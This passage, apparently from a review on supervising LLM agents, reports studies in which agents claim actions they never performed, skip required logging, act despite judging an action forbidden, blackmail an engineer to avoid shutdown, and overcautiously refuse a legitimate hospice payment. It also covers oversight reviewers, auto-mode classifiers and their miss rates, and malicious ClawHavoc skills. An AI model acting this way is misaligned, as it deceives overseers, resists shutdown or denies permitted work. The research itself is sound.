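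*Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* adds a step before testing. Somebody decides whether to keep each old requirement, convert it to a new form or retire it, and then adds any new requirements. If a payment tool were renamed, its approval trigger would be listed as a requirement to convert, so the trigger would be less likely to disappear unnoticed. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the full procedure improves results.

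They also don't allow a check that did not run to count as a pass. In one example, an agent made 171 attempts at online shopping tasks, and usage quotas interrupted 132 of them. It succeeded 27 times, which is 16 percent of all attempts or 69 percent of the 39 that ran. Both figures are correct, but an organisation that saw only the second would not know that the agent had been unavailable for most of the attempts.

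If people redesign an agent after seeing its test results, they need fresh cases for the next test, because the redesign may work only on the cases that prompted it. Reviews of those cases belong in the maintenance term of the cost model. Suppose a supplier changes the underlying model four times a year, and each change requires another 299 expert reviews at $50 each. Requalification then costs about $60,000 a year, as much as writing the original material. If each run saves $40, the company needs about 1,500 more runs every year to cover that cost.

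## What experiments show about LLM agents working under rules written beforehand

Cho and Sun calculated how many expert judgments an organisation needs, but they had to assume that experts would judge consistently. Other researchers have collected such judgments from hundreds of physicians and measured how often the physicians agree. Others have given agents written rules or procedures and checked what the agents did. Experts find it much easier to write their standards in plain language than in MYCIN's rules, but an agent may not follow them.

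### Writing rubrics for medical answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well language models answer health questions. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion describes something an answer should or shouldn't contain and is worth between −10 and 10 points. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might add 8 points if the answer tells the user to call an ambulance, and another might subtract 5 if it suggests waiting until morning. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria each answer meets.

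Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba built a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 medical cases, with 30 yes-or-no criteria each, and recorded how long the work took. A physician needed about 8 hours to write an easy case with its criteria, 12 for a medium one and 16 for a hard one. Another physician then spent 2 to 4 hours reviewing each case. With 900 easy, 800 medium and 800 hard cases, this comes to 29,600 hours of writing and 5,000 to 10,000 of review. The total is 17 to 20 person-years, about as much as MYCIN took.

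Zheng and colleagues put the cost at roughly 1.6 million yuan, which they describe as an order-of-magnitude figure. This works out to 40 to 46 yuan an hour, or about six dollars, which seems low for physicians, so the estimate of hours may be too high.

If the hours are right, each criterion in *ClinConsensus* took 20 to 40 minutes, including review and the writing of the case. CLOT's builders needed an hour per rule, and SACON's needed four. But a rule in an expert system can apply to any patient, whereas about 42 percent of the *ClinConsensus* criteria apply to a single case. Such criteria suit a fixed test, but someone who supervises an agent in advance doesn't know which cases it will handle, so they can write only general criteria.

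General criteria also seem easier to satisfy. Across 11 language models, answers met 60.2 percent of the general criteria, such as clear communication and safety warnings, but 38.8 percent of the criteria about the particular patient's condition. An agent could therefore do well on the rubrics that experts can write beforehand and still give the patient poor advice.

Zheng and colleagues also had physicians answer 285 of the cases and asked a separate group of physicians to score the answers. On average, the answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34 percent. The language models met 40 to 52 percent of the criteria on the full benchmark, even with a stricter grader. The models aren't necessarily better doctors, because an answer gets credit only for what it states, and a physician writing a short reply may leave out steps they would take in practice. But the scores do show that physicians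 put more into a rubric than into an answer. An organisation that required 25 of the 30 criteria would set a standard that most physicians' answers fail.

### How far physicians agree about an answer

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 of the benchmark's physicians. Each physician had decided whether an answer met one of 34 general criteria, and usually two physicians judged the same item. They disagreed on 22.5 percent of the items. The physicians marked 77 percent of criteria as met, so two who judged at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35 percent of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The judges in MYCIN's meningitis trial disagreed about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. Written criteria may have helped HealthBench's physicians agree, although the two tasks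 also differ in other ways.

Differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in judgments, and differences between criteria for 15.8 percent. The other 81.8 percent depended on the particular case and on how each physician reacted to it. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. An organisation therefore can't expect to increase agreement much by choosing its experts more carefully.

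Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. Missing information or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, but genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. Test-case writers can therefore reduce disagreement a little by supplying the missing details.

Physicians disagreed most often about criteria for seeking more context, splitting on 30 percent of items. Emergency referrals came next, at 25.8 percent. The differences are modest, since the lowest rate for any group of criteria was 19.2 percent. But front-loaded oversight depends most on these two kinds of judgment, because someone who writes an escalation trigger has to decide when an agent should ask for more information and when it should hand the case to somebody else.

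### Building a model that judges as an expert would

Physicians can't read every answer a model produces, so developers use another model as a judge to apply the physicians' standards. *TAG* describes how researchers at Microsoft build a similar judge for software that detects cyberattacks. An expert marks sample outputs as valid or invalid and explains each verdict. A language model with written instructions then judges three fifths of the sample, voting three times on each output. Wherever its verdict differs from the expert's, a second model reads the expert's explanation and revises the instructions.

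The researchers test each revision on another fifth of the sample and choose an accurate version that seldom approves what the expert rejected. They keep the last fifth for a final test. Like the pathologist who maintained PEIRS, the expert only judges cases and gives reasons, but here the second model works out the general instruction. The researchers say the expert's labelling still accounts for most of the cost.

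*TAG* uses the model judges together with ordinary software tests. In production, 331 of 931 proposed detection rules passed every stage. In an experiment on one stage with 50 rules, 80 percent of outputs passed all five final tests when the full system was used, compared with 68 percent when the judges were left out during generation. But the same judges supplied three of those five tests, so the result doesn't show whether an expert would have preferred the outputs. *TAG* doesn't report how often the finished judges agree with the expert.

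Zheng and colleagues do report such figures, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to criteria met and criteria missed. Agreement between two groups of physicians averaged 0.772. GPT-5.1's agreement with the physicians averaged 0.759, while a much smaller model trained on about 52,000 of their decisions reached 0.826. The trained model agreed with each group more closely than the groups agreed with each other, perhaps because training on many physicians' decisions averaged out individual quirks.

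*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the summaries that Google displays above its search results, reported similar results for HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1. On 3,000 examples, the grader scored 0.707 for agreement with physicians, compared with 0.681 for physicians' agreement with one another. The researchers then used it to apply 41,180 criteria to the summaries, because their own staff had no clinical training. The physicians had written the criteria for another purpose and took no part in the new study, which is the kind of reuse that advocates of front-loaded oversight hope for.

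A model judge can agree with physicians about as well as they agree with each other and still be stricter than they are. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9 percent of the criteria in *ClinConsensus* as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0 and 54.3 percent. An organisation that replaced its physician judges with GPT-5.1 and kept the same pass mark would unintentionally raise its standard.

Few developers check their LLM judges thoroughly. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the rest had a median of three. Of all 49 studies, 36 did not test for bias, such as a preference for longer answers, and none tested whether a judge's verdicts stayed stable over time. A judge's verdicts could therefore drift without anyone noticing, as happened with the hospital alerts.

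In the same review, agreement with experts also depended heavily on the task, ranging from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documents and from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and likewise found agreement that was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks.

Agreement between two models is even weaker evidence. If the judge and the system it assesses were trained on much the same text, both may lack the same piece of medical knowledge, and the judge will then mark the resulting error as correct. Only a human expert or a model with different gaps would catch it. In 27 of the 49 studies, every judge came from OpenAI's GPT family.

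Rubrics and model judges have removed much of the translation that knowledge engineers used to do. Experts' time remains the bottleneck in knowledge acquisition, because experts still have to write the criteria, label the examples and settle their disagreements.

### Required steps that agents skipped

An agent may fail to follow a rule even when an expert has written it clearly. In the trials for *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Fouad Bousetouane tested agents that gave financial advice, triaged patients or wrote code. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, and a second language model tested them with material the experts had prepared. Each of 47 combinations of agent, subject and testing model went through ten 50-turn conversations, 470 in all.

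One financial agent, built on Opus 4.8, had to call a logging tool after every substantive discussion of finance. It had such discussions in 40 of its 50 turns but called the tool only 10 times. A coding agent built on the same model claimed in 8 of 50 turns to have done something, such as updating its notes, when the software had recorded no such action. Someone who read only the conversation would have thought the work was done.

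Software can count the calls to a logging tool exactly, but someone has to decide which turns were "substantive". Even if half of the 40 turns were too trivial to count, the agent would still have missed at least half of the required calls. The company could avoid the problem by having ordinary software log every turn, so that the agent wouldn't have to remember or interpret the rule.

Another financial agent followed its safety rules too rigidly. It resisted manipulation well and scored about 9 out of 10 for safety, but it failed to complete a legitimate payment request connected with hospice care and scored 4 for task completion.

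These are selected examples, and Bousetouane gives no overall rate at which agents broke their rules. The scores are also hard to interpret. The typical score for completing a task was 8.27 with a small model scoring and 5.00 with the largest. Bousetouane attributes the difference to stricter scoring but hasn't compared any of the scores with human experts' judgments.

### Rules with reversed conditions

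*DiagnosticIQ* turns 118 rules about building equipment into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a machine and some sensor readings and asks which inspection or repair fits, or which one doesn't. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 29 language models, averaging 73.6 percent across types of equipment. Nine practitioners averaged 45 percent on a sample of the questions.

The researchers then reversed every comparison in the conditions, so that "above 80°F" became "below 80°F", and added "None of the above" to the options. The original answer was no longer correct, but Opus 4.6 still chose it 63 percent of the time. None of the eight models they tried chose "None of the above" on more than 24 percent of the questions.

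When the researchers rewrote the symbolic conditions as ordinary prose without changing their meaning, accuracy also fell, by an average of 4.2 percentage points across 17 models. In a harder version with ten options, no model answered more than 51.5 percent of questions correctly in both their original and altered forms. The researchers conclude that the models largely recognise the general form of a rule without working out whether its conditions hold.

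These questions test knowledge of repairs more than obedience to rules, because the prompt contains a rule's conditions but not its conclusion. Reversing a condition may also leave the original answer plausible, as when a stuck valve can make a room either too hot or too cold. The researchers did, however, check the reversed questions by hand. The results are also less precise than one would expect from 6,690 questions. Answers to questions from the same rule tend to be right or wrong together, so the researchers estimate that the 5,180 questions about which action fits provide about as much information as 130 independent ones.

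Even so, expert systems never made this kind of error. MYCIN's interpreter could apply a bad rule, but it did not confuse "above" with "below". For Opus 4.6, each additional arithmetic or comparison operation in a condition cut the odds of a correct answer by 47 percent. A designer can avoid this weakness by having ordinary software check the numerical thresholds and using the language model only where a condition needs interpretation.

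### Judging an action and choosing it

Some developers ask an agent to check its own actions against a policy before it takes them. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the verdict from such a check controls what the agent does. They used three open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect: Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2. Each scenario described a workspace where it was technically possible to take an action that the policy forbade. One prompt asked the model to allow or block the action, and another asked it to choose its next action from a list.

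In some scenarios, a model correctly judged that an action should be blocked but still preferred to take it. To test whether the model had lost information about the policy by the time it chose, researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state while it was judging, then applied the classifier to the state while it was choosing. The classifier could still distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones fairly well, so the information had not disappeared.

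They then altered the model's internal state directly. A change that pushed its verdict strongly towards "block" had only 1 to 4 percent as much effect on its choice of action as an equally large change aimed at that choice. The gap remained when the model gave its verdict and chose its action in the same conversation.

Chen and colleagues measured how strongly a model favoured each action, not what it did over a long task, and larger models may behave differently. But their results suggest that teaching an agent to recognise forbidden actions may not be enough to stop it from taking them. The model's verdict is more useful if separate software refuses to carry out any action marked "block".

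### Procedures written by people and by models

An expert can also tell an agent how to do a task, not just what to avoid. Developers call a stored procedure of this kind a skill. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when to use it, the procedure itself, a condition for stopping, and an interface through which an agent can call it. The first two resemble the "if" and "then" of an expert system's rule, but they can be written in plain English.

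*SkillsBench* (2026) measures how much such procedures help on 87 tasks. Skills prepared by people raised the success rate by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points for agents built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the agents wrote their own skills first and then attempted the tasks with them, their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. An agent that writes a procedure before trying the task can draw only on what it already knows, and may commit itself to a bad plan.

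Later in the year, a program that improves skills automatically overtook the human authors. *Skill∞* (2026) reports these success rates on the same benchmark:

| Source of the skills | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Skill∞, an automatic optimiser | 60.7% |
| People | 56.4% |
| SkillEvolver, another automatic method | 54.5% |
| SkillCreator, another automatic method | 48.0% |
| No skills | 45.5% |
| The agent itself | 42.9% |

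Skill∞ starts from a generic text and refines it for the task. It came first in software engineering, media and mathematics, but not in the other five fields, which include finance and office work. An optimiser also needs a measure of success. The benchmark tests whether each task succeeded, but the research leader whose agent declined students' meetings had no such test. She would have had to decide what a well-run calendar looked like before a program could improve the agent's procedure for managing it.

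Skills prepared by people can also make results worse, as Jiang and colleagues report they did on 16 of 84 tasks in the benchmark's first version. Skills from strangers can also be malicious. In an attack known as ClawHavoc, nearly 1,200 such skills got into a major marketplace for agents and stole users' passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

### Finding the decisions that need an expert

An expert with little time should spend it on the decisions that matter most. Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SynAct*, propose a way to find them. They run an agent eight times on the same task and look for points where different runs reached the same situation but took different actions. They then calculate how much the action reveals about the final outcome:

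score = H(O) − H(O | A)

The score is H(O) − H(O | A), where H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome in bits and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Suppose four runs search one database table and four search another. If each table leads to its own final answer, the action determines the outcome and the score is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If all eight runs end with the same answer, the score is 0, and an expert who corrected the choice of table would probably change nothing. If three of the four runs with the first table and one of the four with the second end with one answer, and the rest end with another, the score is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

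The calculation doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it can identify an important decision even if all eight runs failed, as long as they failed in different ways.

The expert receives the highest-scoring decisions together and writes an instruction of two to four lines and a description of the mistake it should prevent. The agent first tries each new task without the instruction. If it fails and the record shows that mistake, it tries again with the instruction. The instruction therefore applies only where the mistake occurs, as with ripple-down rules.

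Accuracy rose by an average of 11.7 percentage points, and it rose in all 16 combinations of four models and four sets of tasks. Limiting when the instruction applied was important. In one comparison, a weak agent that received instructions on every attempt lost up to 17.6 points.

The "expert" in these experiments was Claude Opus, a stronger language model. Liu and colleagues intend a human specialist to fill that role in practice, but they showed only that a strong model can correct weaker ones efficiently. A person might take much longer to read the same evidence, or write a vaguer instruction.

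The experiments also relied on the tests that came with each set of tasks. An agent stopped if its first attempt passed, so the new instruction could not turn a success into a failure. An agent that handles mail has no such test to check its work, and it can't take back a message and try again.

### Training a model on reasons

Instructions and skills don't change the underlying model. Developers can also put their judgment into the model's training, where they have to choose between teaching it what to do and why. Clancey had found that MYCIN's rules lacked the reasons behind them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines whether teaching reasons improves the behaviour of Anthropic's models.

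Earlier versions of Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training a model on examples of good responses reduced the rate of blackmail from 22 to 15 percent. When the same responses also included the ethical reasoning behind them, the rate fell to 3 percent.

The researchers then tried examples in which an AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas, a situation that looks nothing like the test. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. In another experiment (ice-ice-bear, 2026), they trained a model on documents about Claude's values and on stories about AI characters who behave admirably, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent.

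According to an account on MarketNews, training Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios similar to the test brought its rate of blackmail close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. A low rate of misbehavior on a test can therefore be misleading if the developer trained the model on similar cases.

These experiments show that reasons helped a model keep to a norm, but not whether reasons help it recognise a justified exception, such as giving tetracycline to a child who would otherwise die. A model that had just learned the rule "never blackmail anyone" more thoroughly would have done equally well on the main test.

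*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, and the company uses it in training. In it, Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules and explains the rules it does set. It accepts that fixed rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, so it keeps a few absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as helping to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

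### Safety specifications for teams of agents

Agents that behave well alone may behave worse in teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compared single agents with teams on software and consulting tasks. The agents in teams checked less for problems and were more likely to ignore or deflect them. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves it to the others to act. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s in people who witness emergencies.

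Teams of agents behaved more safely when one agent was the named safety lead, or when the coordinator published a safety specification for the others. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

The specification came from the team's coordinator, so the experiment doesn't show that one written by an outside expert months earlier would work as well. It also doesn't show that the specification helped because of the expertise it contained. Naming a safety lead without adding any rules helped too, so teams may have benefited mainly from knowing who was responsible for dealing with a problem.

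## What deployments show about supervising agents at runtime

If agents don't reliably follow rules written beforehand, a person can instead watch them work and stop them when necessary. But supervisors also miss things, especially when they have other work to do and the agent is usually right, so a fair comparison between written rules and runtime oversight has to look at oversight as people actually practise it.

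### People supervising a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people build small features in Python with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it broke a written requirement but passed the check. The researchers told participants that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

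Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded result, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost equally confident when they succeeded, so a supervisor's confidence is a poor indicator of whether the work is correct.

Few of these failures came from not checking at all. Participants relied on the automatic check alone in only six of the 71 tasks. In 23 others, they made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero, but someone had to think of that test. In 35 tasks, participants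 produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They missed what it showed in five of these, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience using AI agents made no detectable difference. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than practice at supervising, and an expert can put some of that knowledge into a test beforehand. A refund test written once would catch this error every time, however tired the supervisor was, but it would miss errors its author never considered.

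Halfway through, participants learned how their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They checked no more often than before, but their checks were better targeted. A visible failure also seemed to make them more alert, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task separated the two. The second group included only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. If the effect is real, supervision will get worse as agents improve, because supervisors will see longer runs of correct work between failures.

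The 39 percent is specific to this study's tasks and planted defects. The proportion of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have paid more attention to a serious one. Careful supervision also takes time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing it.

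### Approving one request at a time

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command that could do damage. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of the requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent.

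A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI agent OpenAI uses to review requests from its coding agent, Codex, approves about 99 percent of them. To find out whether reviewers notice danger, someone has to test them with dangerous requests.

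Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937, or 89 percent. Only six of the commands that people blocked got past the automated check, so using both would have blocked 943.

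The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17 percent of dangerous commands early and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because people who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. A developer protecting a company's database would probably block more than 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, but even four times that rate would miss nearly half of them.

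Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3 percent of its requests to run particular commands. They may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because they see a danger, but they are evidently reading it. This fits Baum and colleagues' argument for moving supervisors' effort from monitoring to planning.

### Replacing the person who approves

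Both companies responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. OpenAI introduced its reviewing agent in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little harm, and needs permission to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The other 720 would once have interrupted the user. The reviewing agent approves 713 of them and rejects seven. After four of the rejections, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops to ask the user. Sessions stop for a human about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

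In August 2026 Anthropic made a similar system, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic describes how it handles an action:

1. Reading files and editing the project's own files go ahead without review.
2. For most other actions, a language model makes a quick decision to allow or block, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the model considers the action again with more careful reasoning.
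4. If the answer is still to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system hands the decision to the user.

The reviewing model applies more than 20 written rules, which forbid actions such as deleting stored data in bulk or switching off security logs. Customers can add rules and exceptions and list the systems they trust. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get around a rule.

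This is calibration-time oversight in a commercial product, where a model applies the written rules to each action. The companies adopted it partly because runtime approval by users worked badly and partly because users wanted fewer interruptions.

In early tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous ones that Claude had attempted in real sessions. With so few dangerous cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change and the agent overwrites the project's shared history, the reviewing model might treat the request as permission.

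A user who reads the request carefully knows what they meant, but a set of rules can only approximate it. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A simulated limit on attention

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asks whether sending more actions to a human can make an agent less safe. A reviewer who receives 500 actions a day checks more than one who receives five, but may be approving them automatically by the time a dangerous one arrives.

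Turan assumes a formula for fatigue rather than measuring it. After ℓ reviews, the probability that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, is right 60 percent of the time after 45, and drops to 20 percent after 65. The formula has no term for rest. Turan applied it to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, each with a risk score from a language model, and varied the score at which an action went to the reviewer.

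| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if all are referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, referring every action is worse than referring about two thirds of them. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire quickly, so it isn't evidence about real people. The percentages also come from an unusual set of actions. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking, but most requests in ordinary use are probably harmless.

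Anthropic's experiment measured a decline in reviewers' performance, but it doesn't match the curve Turan assumes. Turan's reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. If that is typical, sending people fewer requests will help only a little. They would also need a reason to read each request and enough information to judge it.

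### How organisations supervise the agents they use

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Its main results concern the 86 surveyed systems that were in use or on trial. Sixty of those 86 respondents reported how many steps their system ran before a human intervened. For 68 percent of them it was at most ten, and for 47 percent it was fewer than five.

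The paper also reports that 74 percent of systems "depend primarily on human evaluation". That figure comes from 31 answers to a question that let respondents choose several methods. About 23 teams therefore used human evaluation, but it may not have been their main method. About half of those who answered also used a language model as a judge.

These systems have limits set in advance as well as human review. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. Another investigates faults in a company's software and writes reports for engineers, but has no permission to change the live system. An agent with such a narrow job may finish within ten steps anyway, so a low step count doesn't necessarily mean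 a person is watching closely.

Two teams had a language model rate its confidence in each answer. Experts received the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest, much as nurses inspected GermWatcher's output.

Pan and colleagues found many of their respondents through professional networks and relied on developers' accounts of their own systems. The researchers present the results as evidence of how leading teams work rather than as fixed estimates. The data are also about a year old, and coding agents have since become considerably more independent. Amplifying's *Autonomy and trust* examined 230 agent-written code changes that projects accepted in May and June 2026, and found that 44.3 percent had no human reviewer other than the author, though the person running the agent may have read the code without leaving a record. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development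 but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often.

### AI prescribing in Utah

Utah is testing a more formal way to reduce human review. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the first such pilot in medicine, announced in January 2026. The pilot lets a system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs.

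The system may only renew what a physician has already prescribed. It can't change a dose, and it can't renew controlled substances or injections. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists conditions under which the system must hand the case to a physician, such as conflicting information or signs that a drug may be causing a problem. In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacist, and the company checks 10 percent of cases.

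Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. The system referred the other 28 percent of cases to a physician. Reviewers considered 69 percent of these referrals appropriate and the rest too cautious.

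When the first physician wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. The first or second physician approved 97 percent of the recommendations. The second review could only raise this rate, because it excluded renewals that the first physician had approved. A second physician might have objected to some of those.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. The physicians judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention another drug, neither they nor the AI would know about any interaction with it. In May 2026 the state considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

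Like the 97 percent approval rate for Claude Code, an agreement rate of 91 percent doesn't show how carefully the physicians looked. Doctronic could find out by adding a few recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the physicians catch. This would be safe in the first phase if the software kept those recommendations from reaching a pharmacy.

The pilot's limits can also change in response to its results. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where reviewers found it too cautious. The company presumably saves money on every case that a physician doesn't have to see, although the state says that its agreements give companies nothing to gain by escalating less. Someone independent should therefore check changes to the system's limits.

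Doctronic could originally ask to move to the second phase after 250 renewals in total. That is an average of 1.3 renewals for each of the 192 drugs, so many drugs could have advanced without being tested. The state now requires 250 renewals within each group of medications. Even 250 reviews without an error would only support the claim that a group's error rate is below about 1.2 percent.

A second kind of pilot lets the AI decide more. In October 2026 a system from Nolla Health began diagnosing acne and issuing new prescriptions. It may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and not oral drugs, including the powerful acne treatment isotretinoin. The software blocks or refers patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne or a known medical reason to avoid the treatment.

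Human review in pilots of this kind decreases in three stages, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy:

| Stage | Human review | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy | At least 95 percent agreement with the physicians, and no missed exclusions, across hundreds of cases |
| 2 | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the system has issued them | The state's account gives none |
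| 3 | Auditors check at least 10 percent each month, and every reported injury or clinical disagreement | None |

A performance standard is safer than a fixed number of cases, because a system that does badly can't advance just by treating more patients. But a system can meet a 95 percent agreement standard even if physicians object to one prescription in 20, and after the first stage such prescriptions would go out before a physician had seen them.

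Sampling makes errors harder to find later. If the system wrote 300 prescriptions a month and 3 percent were wrong, auditors who checked 30 of the 300 would have about a 40 percent chance of seeing no errors that month. The company must report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. That safeguard depends on somebody connecting the injury with the prescription.

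The limits on which drugs the system can prescribe and which patients it can treat apply at every stage, so they still protect people after most human review has stopped. They reduce the harm from a wrong choice, though they don't make the system's choices more accurate. A mistaken prescription for azelaic acid cream is much less dangerous than one for isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects.

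### Keeping limits up to date

Utah had to revise its limits during Doctronic's first year. Besides changing the rule for the second phase, it removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache medicines, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board had called for the whole pilot to stop, complaining that it had learned of the system only after patients were using it. The board and the AI office then set up a joint working group.

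Users of coding agents write limits too, usually as rules in a settings file that let certain commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules allowed any command that runs a Python program. Since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, such a rule permits almost anything. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had written the same kind of rule.

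People probably wrote most of these rules to stop the interruptions, without deciding that every Python program was safe. Their settings files therefore reflect how annoying the requests were, and are weak evidence of how much risk the users would accept on reflection. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

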